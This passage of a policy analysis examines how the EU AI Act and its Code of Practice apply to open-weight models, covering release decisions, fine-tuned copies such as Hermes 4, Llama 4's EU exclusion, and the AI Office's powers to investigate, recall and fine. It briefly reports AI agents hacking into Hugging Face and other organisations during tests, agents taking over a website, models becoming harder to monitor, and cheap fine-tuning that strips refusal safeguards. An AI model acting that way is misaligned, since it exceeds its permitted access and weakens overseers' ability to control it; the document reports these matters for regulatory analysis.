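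The clause leaves unclear how to compare two models with different strengths. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51 per cent on a cyber index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, behind the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 57 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 56. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, Large 4 led the open models with 41 per cent against 31 for V4.1 Flash. Neither Large 4 nor V4.1 Flash is clearly inferior overall. The Code's glossary also defines "model" as one with systemic risk, so on a literal reading a strong open model outside that category cannot trigger the exemption, even though a thief could download it just as easily.

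### Could the Code require a company to withhold weights?

The Code does not ban open-weight releases, but it could require a signatory to cancel one. Signatories agree to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must restrict the model, withdraw it, recall it or "not make the model available on the market", as necessary. They must then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

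The same model could pass as a paid service and fail as a download, because the decision depends on how the company distributes it. Suppose a developer's framework rules out models that let a novice plan an attack on a power grid, and testing shows that its model can do this. On the company's servers, filters and account checks stop nearly every attempt, and the company reasonably finds the remaining risk acceptable. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters. Under its framework, the developer could sell access but would have to keep the weights private until it found a safeguard that users could not remove.

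A signatory cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and changing the licence affects only those who obey it, so the signatory has to make the right decision about release before it publishes the weights. The Code helps a little by requiring a safety margin that allows for future improvements in capability and the possibility that people will disable safeguards, and this margin ought to be wide for open weights.

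The weak point is that each company writes its own criteria. Signatories must describe and justify them, define measurable levels of capability, and include at least one level the model has not reached. Nothing prevents a company from setting that level leniently. The AI Office sees the framework and the reasoning, but the Code gives it no veto or waiting period. If it thinks the criteria are too lax, it has to persuade the company or use its powers under the Act.

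There is a decent case for this arrangement. Regulators do not yet know enough to set numerical limits on risks such as assistance with a cyberattack, and a limit written into a 2025 document would already be out of date. A company that must explain its reasons in writing to a regulator that can fine it has some incentive to be honest. But that incentive is weakest when companies are racing for market share, because releasing a model a month after a rival may make the release worth much less.

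### "The risk is already out there"

Developers of open models often argue that one more release adds little danger when people can already download a model that is as capable. Mistral could make this argument about Large 4's cyber risk, because V4.1 Flash scores higher on the cyber index. The argument has some merit, since withholding Large 4 would not take V4.1 Flash away from attackers and would deprive defenders of a European model they can run themselves.

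The Code gives the argument limited weight. Signatories may look at the "capabilities of other models available on the market" when they gather background information, so existing models can inform the estimate of how much harm a new one would do. But signatories must still decide whether the risk from their own model is acceptable, and pointing to a more dangerous model is not enough to justify that decision.

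A separate rule lets companies do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company then doesn't have to use independent evaluators, publish a summary or update its report on the model every six months.

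A competitor's open release usually can't meet the conditions for a reference model. The model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have been through the Code's full process, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model to have carried out the full assessment itself, and the weights alone don't provide enough information for that. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, so V4.1 Flash is unlikely to qualify. One of Mistral's older models might, but Large 4 is presumably more capable than all of them.

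This is a sensible limit. If any downloadable model could serve as the reference, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest, and developers could use each release to justify the next. The exception for models from before July 2025 is harder to defend. It allows Llama 3.1 405B, which no one has assessed under the Code, to count as a safe reference unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise. The exception matters less every month, because most new models are more capable than the best ones of early 2025.

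### The Model Report

The company reports all of this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It describes the model's design, the evaluations and all relevant results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also covers the safeguards and their limitations, the outside evaluators' findings, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies, which under EU law have fewer than 250 staff, may give less detail. Mistral is too large to qualify, because its science team alone has about 300 people. The Code also lets somewhat larger "small mid-caps" give less detail, and Mistral might or might not be one.

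The most useful part for open weights is probably the list of conditions under which the company's reasoning would fail. A company that hosts its model can respond when one of these conditions occurs. But suppose a company publishes the weights on the assumption that nobody can cheaply remove a safeguard, and somebody does. The company can warn the AI Office and its users, but it cannot repair the copies people have downloaded. The AI Office would at least know from the list which assumption had failed.

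The deadlines work less well for staged releases. The first report is due when the model goes on the market, which for Large 4 was at the preview. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report on time and the full one up to 15 business days later. For Large 4, the full report could have arrived as late as 27 October, the day Mistral had planned to publish the weights.

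Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench from 28 to 41 per cent. After a material change like this, the company must complete a new assessment and an updated report before it releases the new version. But it has five business days after approving the updated report to send it to the AI Office, and can ask for the same 15-day extension. The AI Office could therefore receive the report on the final weights a week or more after people had downloaded them. A week's delay does little harm with a hosted model, but for open weights it would be better to amend the Code, by one line, to require the updated report before publication.

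The public learns much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. There is a good argument that publication is always necessary for open weights, since the people who run and modify the model need to know its dangers, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company.

### Monitoring and incidents after release

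Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. The Code requires Mistral to study how customers use Large 4 through its own services, but Mistral can't see how people use copies they run elsewhere. For those copies, the Code's other examples of monitoring are more useful: searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of the model, paying people who report flaws, and setting up anonymous reporting channels.

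Independent researchers are the other source of information. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of a model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts as giving access, so an open developer meets much of this duty automatically, and researchers can look for problems without permission. The company would still have to provide the version with the fewest safeguards, which is usually separate and private.

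After a serious incident, the company must send a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities within a set number of days.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
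| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes *aware* of its model's involvement, which makes them much looser for open weights. Suppose a gang uses a copy of Large 4 on rented servers to break into a hospital network. Mistral has no record of it. Months later, a security firm analyses the gang's tools and identifies the model, and Mistral has five days from when it learns this. It must then describe what led to the incident, including the inputs the gang used, but only to the best of its knowledge, which may be limited to what the security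 firm published. If the gang had altered the model first, it might be unclear whether Mistral was still responsible for the copy.

Signatories must look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and must tell users and downstream developers how to report problems to them or to the AI Office. These are the main ways an open-weight developer can detect incidents, so a company that neglected them would learn of few and have few to report. The AI Office should be somewhat suspicious of a short list of incidents from such a company.

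The Code also requires monitoring only until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A company retires a hosted model by switching it off. If Mistral deleted Large 4 from Hugging Face, other people could still share it, and the Code does not make clear whether the deletion would count as retirement. If it did, a developer could end its monitoring by removing a file that thousands of people had already copied.

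### What the taskforce and the studies have settled

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes its job as coordinating on guidance, technical developments and research. Meta and the other open-weight developers that did not sign the Code have no seat, so Mistral is one of the few members with direct experience of releasing very large models openly. The taskforce does not appear to have published any guidance on open weights so far.

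The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published the day before Large 4's weights, is a detailed study of the safety chapter's commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The Code distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The study interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

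No one can reverse the release of a model's weights, so it matters who checks the risks beforehand. Under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. In a large company, this would separate the person eager to publish the weights from the person who checks whether the risk assessment supports publishing them.

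In a joint statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for regular updates, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. They said they had written the chapter for the roughly 5 to 15 providers whose models match the most advanced ones. The compute threshold is likely to cover many more. A procedure that suits OpenAI could be a heavy burden for a university group that trained one large open model, and the drafters would rather keep such groups out of the systemic-risk tier than weaken the procedure.

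## Hermes 4 and Llama 4: who answers for modified copies and for models barred from Europe

In August 2025 Nous Research, an American company that modifies open-weight models, released Hermes 4 405B, which it made by further training the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Hermes 4 has the same size and design as that Llama model but behaves differently. The AI Act puts the duties for a model on its provider, but it does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version.

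Hermes 4 is a useful case because Nous set out to change how the model responds to instructions. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls it "neutrally-aligned". *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) says the previous version's training data strongly encourages it to follow instructions exactly and neutrally, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. A novelist or a security researcher may have good reasons to want such a model, but developers rely on refusals as one of the safeguards when they argue that a powerful model is safe to release.

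### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original amount, the Commission uses a substitute figure.

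| What the modifier can work out | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute | One third of that figure |
| Not the compute, but the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 |
| Not the compute, and the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23 |

Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line for anyone modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. Teknium and colleagues report training the 405-billion-weight version of Hermes 4 on 56 billion tokens:

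6 × 405 billion × 56 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1 per cent of the line. The hardware figures support the estimate, since the run took 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. Even at each chip's full speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, which no real training run reaches, they would have done about 6.4 × 10^23 operations, or 5 per cent of the line.

Because Llama 3.1 405B is above the systemic-risk threshold, the count might also have to include compute spent on private synthetic data. Hermes 4's training data contains about 19 billion tokens, most of them synthetic, and Nous discarded many of the answers it generated. But with a generator as large as Llama 3.1 405B, Nous would have had to generate more than 15 trillion tokens to reach the line, about 800 times as many as it kept.

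In practice the rule mostly compares the amount of text used to modify a model with the amount used to train it, because a larger model takes more compute per token in both cases. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. To become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B, Nous would have had to train it on about 5.2 trillion tokens. Its 192 chips processed 56 billion tokens in about two weeks, so 5.2 trillion would have taken them roughly four years.

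The substitute figures work less well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a newer model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time. A modifier who could not estimate how much compute Meta had used could train the model on about 13 trillion tokens before becoming a provider if it has systemic risk, but only about 130 billion if it does not. The modifier would therefore have to know whether the model has systemic risk, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list that would show this.

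### What a modifier owes above the line

For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's ordinary duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The modifier's obligations are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all four safety duties of Article 55. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification, and probably could not, since an evaluator has to test the whole model.

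### Changing safeguards cheaply

Changing how a model responds to requests takes far less training than giving it its general abilities. Someone can therefore weaken the safeguards of a model with systemic risk using far less than a third of the original training compute. Under the Commission's indicative rule, that person does not become a provider and does not have to test the result, notify anyone or report incidents.

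For now, nobody seems to have to meet the safety duties for Hermes 4 405B. Nous is far below the threshold, and Meta has until August 2027 to comply for the original model. This probably does little harm, because Hermes 4 405B builds on a 2024 model that newer open-weight models have overtaken. The gap will matter more when someone modifies a model that can give real help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

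Two further gaps come from the way the Commission counts:

- **Crossing the systemic-risk threshold in two steps.** Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and somebody else adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so neither of them is clearly the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission's consultation draft had a test for combined compute that would have caught this. The final guidelines do not include it.
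- **Repeated small changes.** Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications add up. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

The Commission has some room to act against a modifier below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which could cover a model that has lost its safeguards. But the Commission has also told companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. A company that relied on that statement would have a strong complaint if the Commission pursued it for a much smaller change.

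### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission wanted most businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. When the guidelines came out, a spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, and other outlets that many European businesses do not develop their own models. A company that trains a model on its customer emails usually creates no new danger, and a lower threshold might have imposed those duties on thousands of such companies. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

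Critics reply that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of further training on narrow material makes a model misbehave much more widely. They would keep the one-third rule but add a "consequence scan", a short, structured check of what could go wrong. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it had used.

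They are right about the evidence. Nous, for example, used less than half a per cent of Llama's original compute to make Hermes 4, which behaves noticeably differently. The scan would be most useful for companies that are careless rather than malicious. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to scan honestly, although the Commission would at least have a legal basis for pursuing them. The scan would also burden small companies making harmless changes. Requiring it only for modifications of models with systemic risk would spare most of them and still cover the most important cases.

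Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's general-purpose model should count as a provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. That could cover modifiers who publish under their own names, as Nous does. The Commission has not adopted this view.

Other rules fill part of the gap. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a hiring tool built on a modified model, however little compute the modification took. Hacker and Holweg expect companies that substantially modify a model to count as manufacturers under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. People harmed by a defect could then claim compensation from them, but this would not require anyone to test the model first.

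### What stays with the original developer

Meta's responsibility for Llama 3.1 405B does not end when someone else modifies it, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts throughout the model's life. The Commission treats those who make large modifications as providers because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its assessment.

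Meta can foresee such changes to Llama, because Nous published Hermes 3, also based on the 405-billion-weight model, the month after Meta released the weights. When its duties begin, Meta should therefore assume in its assessment that people will train the model to refuse less.

Meta can do little about the modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring original developers to monitor modifications and revoke access if a customer breaks the rules. That could work where customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, but it would not work for downloaded weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of Llama models that other people run.

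### Llama 4 and the European exclusion

A developer that wants to avoid the EU's duties might try to keep its model out of the EU. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model there, as Silicon UK reported in *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. A multimodal model handles images or other media as well as text. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025.

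Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. However, the restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains one of the models. A Berlin start-up therefore cannot build on these models under the licence, but its staff may use an American app that does.

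Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold inside the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market once the product is. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. If it has, the company that sells the product becomes the provider of both the model and the product.

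Meta's exclusion almost certainly fails this test. In its FAQ, Meta tells companies based outside the EU that they may sell products containing the multimodal models in the EU, and that the restriction limits only the rights of EU-based companies and individuals. So if a Texan company puts Llama 4 into an app and sells the app in France, Meta is the provider of the model and the Texan company is the provider of the app. Meta would have the ordinary duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The safety duties probably would not apply, because the released Llama 4 models are not among those that Epoch AI placed above the systemic-risk threshold.

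The transition period covers the model only if the first such product reached the EU before 2 August 2025. Otherwise Meta's duties already apply.

A developer could write a stricter licence that forbade any use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. The Texan company would then break the licence by selling its app in France, and would also become the provider of a model it had not trained. It could test the model, since it has the weights, but it would struggle to summarise training data it had never seen. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to meet the safety duties. Most such companies would choose another model, which is presumably what the Commission intends, since it says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

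The rule applies only when somebody sells or deploys a product. A person in Lyon who gets an excluded model from a friend and runs it at home has put nothing on the market. The guidelines also do not discuss people who upload someone else's excluded model to a site that Europeans can use. The uploader did not develop the model, so they fit the definition of a provider poorly, and the developer would say that it had kept the model out of Europe.

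Meta has not kept the restriction on all its newer models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, which has no European exclusion.

### What the law asks of sites that host weights

Most people download weights from a few large sites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The Act's rules for general-purpose models impose no duties on these sites as hosts. In an example from the European Commission, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is the provider. The Act also imposes duties on distributors, but it defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, and weights alone are not a system. Hugging Face therefore does not have to check whether a developer has notified the Commission or tested a model before publishing it. A host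 that develops and publishes its own models is the provider of those models.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content. Hosts can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up, but they have no general duty to search for it. The definition of illegal content is broad and might include a model whose provider is breaking the AI Act, but this reading is untested. It would not cover Hermes 4, because under the one-third rule Nous has no provider's duties to break.

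CERRE describes model-hosting platforms as influential intermediaries that fit poorly into the Act's simple chain from model to system to user. These platforms can control access to models, as Hugging Face did when it enforced Meta's licence, rather than EU law, for Llama 3.2's multimodal models. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on the site's pages for those models, which said that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

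It would be reasonable to ask large hosts to go slightly further and require anyone who uploads a modified version of a model with systemic risk to name the original and state how much compute the modification took. The AI Office could then test the most downloaded modified models first. Checking every upload for danger would be far too much work for a host, and strict rules might push some uploaders towards file-sharing networks like the one where Meta's first LLaMA model leaked.

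## The requests of August 2026: how the AI Office investigates and punishes

The AI Office first used its powers over model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The best-known cases since then concern closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission has not announced a case about an open-weight model. It has the same powers over both kinds of model, but several work quite differently once people have downloaded the weights.

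The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the Commission confirmed the requests to reporters on 1 September, which is probably why some accounts date them to September.

### What the AI Office asked

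The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described both in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked:

- how they protect the models and the hardware, so that neither people nor AI can steal the weights
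- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data and some that had not answered the AI Office's informal questions about copyright. The duties on training-data summaries and copyright apply even to open-source models that qualify for the exemption, so a small developer with a permissive licence could well have received these questions.

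Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. If Mistral's Large 4 is in that tier, for example, Mistral may have had to answer these questions as well as the ones on copyright.

An open-weight developer would have little to tell the AI Office about theft after release or use on other people's machines. Admitting this would not in itself show a breach, but the Office could ask what the developer does instead.

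### Who received the requests

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen later confirmed that Chinese start-ups had received requests, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the recipients probably include several open-weight developers.

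Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. A request is therefore not a sign that the Commission suspects a company of anything, since the AI Office may have sent it simply because it knew little about the company.

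### What had followed by December

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, just before the powers took effect. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported the discussions on 31 July. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the company's agents taking over a website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict,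 withdraw or recall models.

Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

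On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then it had announced no formal proceedings, compulsory model evaluations, orders or fines under these powers.

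The companies may have a good defence. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were already questioning in September how far the powers extend. Lawyers have since pointed out that both companies' incidents happened during testing, and that the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The research defence is less useful to a developer that has published its weights, because its model is already on the market.

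Four months without a formal case is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Office's position to early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. That pace may be tolerable for a hosted model, because its provider can still restrict or repair it when the case ends, but it is too slow to stop an open-weight model from spreading, which takes days.

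### Dialogue and information requests

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over model providers, but it prefers to start with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it will continue and "if anything, intensify" these talks, which are not binding. With an open-weight developer, they are most useful before release, when the AI Office can still persuade the developer to run another test or delay publication.

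If talking with the provider is not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and list the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can still question an open-source developer about its model if the developer is exempt from preparing the standard documentation.

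The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. Under that law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. The Commission can also demand information through a binding decision. The company must then answer by the deadline or risk a fine, though it can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

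The AI Act distinguishes the two less clearly. Article 91 mentions only a "request", and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with one. Read literally, this means a company that ignored the August letter already risks a fine. In practice, though, the Commission seems to be following the competition-law pattern. Euractiv reports that it can send a second request if a company doesn't respond to the first, and that the company risks a fine if it doesn't respond to the second.

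The power to request information is almost as useful after people have downloaded the weights, because the developer still has the relevant records. The AI Office could ask Mistral for its training records to find out whether Large 4 passed the compute threshold. These would be much more reliable than an estimate from press reports. It could also ask what the company's tests found before release and who decided the results were acceptable.

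But a developer can't hand over information it never had, such as logs from other people's servers. Article 91 also covers only providers, so the Commission can't use it to question a hospital or a criminal running a copy of the model.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

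Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission requests access by a decision that must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the weights, the source code, the provider's hosting infrastructure, or any access that the provider's own staff have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

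The experts must be independent of all providers. Before appointing one, the Commission looks at shared ownership, staff and funding, and at any contracts with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. The check on contracts could rule out many of the best-qualified people, because providers hire outside specialists to test their models. The provider can object to the choice of expert.

The AI Office can skip much of this procedure when a model's weights are open, because it can download the public version and retrain it as an attacker would. It still needs suitable hardware. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so running it requires at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-weight model such as Large 4 needs about 2 terabytes. The Commission can afford to rent such machines, but it also needs staff who know how to use them.

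A formal access decision is still useful for anything the provider has kept private, such as its training code or a version it never trained to refuse requests. Comparing that version with the public one would show how much the safeguards achieve. The AI Office also needs a formal evaluation before it can order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, so it can't base such an order only on an outside researcher's findings or its own informal tests.

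### Commitments and orders

Before ordering anything, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph likens this to competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no finding of infringement. The Commission can reopen the matter if the provider breaks its commitments.

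Commitments would suit an open-weight developer that plans further releases. Mistral, for example, could promise to send the AI Office its full report on its next model before publishing the weights, a step the Code of Practice does not require. A commitment about Large 4 would achieve much less, since Mistral cannot bind the people who already have the weights.

If the provider offers nothing adequate, Article 93 lets the Commission require it to:

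- comply with its ordinary duties, such as publishing a training summary
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first of these works about as well for open models as for closed ones. A developer can publish a missing training summary years after release, and it will be just as informative to anyone who still uses the model.

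Mitigation is harder. Once people have downloaded the weights, a provider could publish a retrained version, release a separate filter and warn users about the fault. A careful company would probably install the new version, but someone who wanted the dangerous capability would keep the old one.

The Commission can also impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if it finds on an initial assessment that the provider has broken the Act, and if the case is urgent, either because of a risk of serious damage to health or safety or on other public-interest grounds. The measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". In an emergency, EU product rules let an authority act and hear the company afterwards.

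This may be the Commission's most valuable power over open weights. Suppose a developer offers a model through its paid interface and announces that the weights will follow in three weeks, as Mistral did. If the AI Office finds during the preview that the model gives serious help with a biological attack, and that the developer never tested for this, the Commission could block the release of the weights before anyone has a copy. It could not do this if the developer published the weights without warning.

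Interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. They appear in the Commission's implementing regulation on procedures but not in the Act's articles on model providers, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. The Commission's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

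### What a recall could reach

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Recall means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Users who send back a copy of a model's weights still have the original file, so recalling weights means asking people to delete them.

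An order addressed to an open-weight provider would have very different effects depending on where the model was:

| Where the model is | Could the order change it? |
|---|---|
| The provider's download page, including its page on a site such as Hugging Face | Yes. The provider can delete the files or block visitors from the EU |
| The provider's own hosted services and products | Yes. The provider can switch the model off |
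| Future versions | Yes. The provider would need to fix the fault before offering them in the EU |
| Other companies' hosted services | Only if they depend on a contract with the provider or choose to cooperate |
| Copies on businesses' own servers | The provider can ask for deletion but usually cannot check |
| Copies that other people have uploaded, including on foreign sites | No, unless the site agrees to remove them |
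| Private copies | No |

The main legal limit is that Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission can order Mistral to delete its page on Hugging Face, but it can't use Article 93 to order Hugging Face to delete a copy somebody else uploaded. An order to Meta about Llama 3.1 also wouldn't cover Hermes 4, Nous's fine-tune of that model. Nous is not a provider under the one-third rule, so there may be nobody to whom the Commission could send a separate order about Hermes 4.

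The open licence that helps a model qualify for the open-source exemption can also make it harder to recall. Apache 2.0, which Apertus and Meta's Muse Glimmer use, grants rights that the developer cannot revoke. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could stop distributing the model but could not end existing users' right to run it or pass it on.

The order would cover the EU market, so a developer might comply by blocking visitors from the EU and leaving the files up for everyone else. People in the EU could get around the block with a virtual private network or ask someone abroad for a copy.

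National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, which they could use against some of the remaining copies. If a German company built a customer-service product on a recalled model, the German authority could investigate the product and, if it posed a risk, order the company to fix or withdraw it. This would help with businesses that operate openly, but not with criminals or with enthusiasts who run the model at home.

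A recall could still be worth ordering. Many people would stop using a model if it disappeared from the usual sites, and companies with legal departments would be reluctant to keep it. A recall would help most if the main danger came from careless or curious users. It would probably do almost nothing to stop a state or a well-organised criminal group, and the publicity might prompt people to save copies.

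A blanket recall could also make matters worse. If the developer had fixed the fault in a newer version, removing every version would leave users with only their old copies. The Commission would do better to require the developer to withdraw the faulty version, keep the repaired one available, and tell users why they should switch. It should then judge the developer on whether those steps were taken, since the developer can't control whether the old files disappear.

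### Fines

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is €6 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 7.5 per cent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

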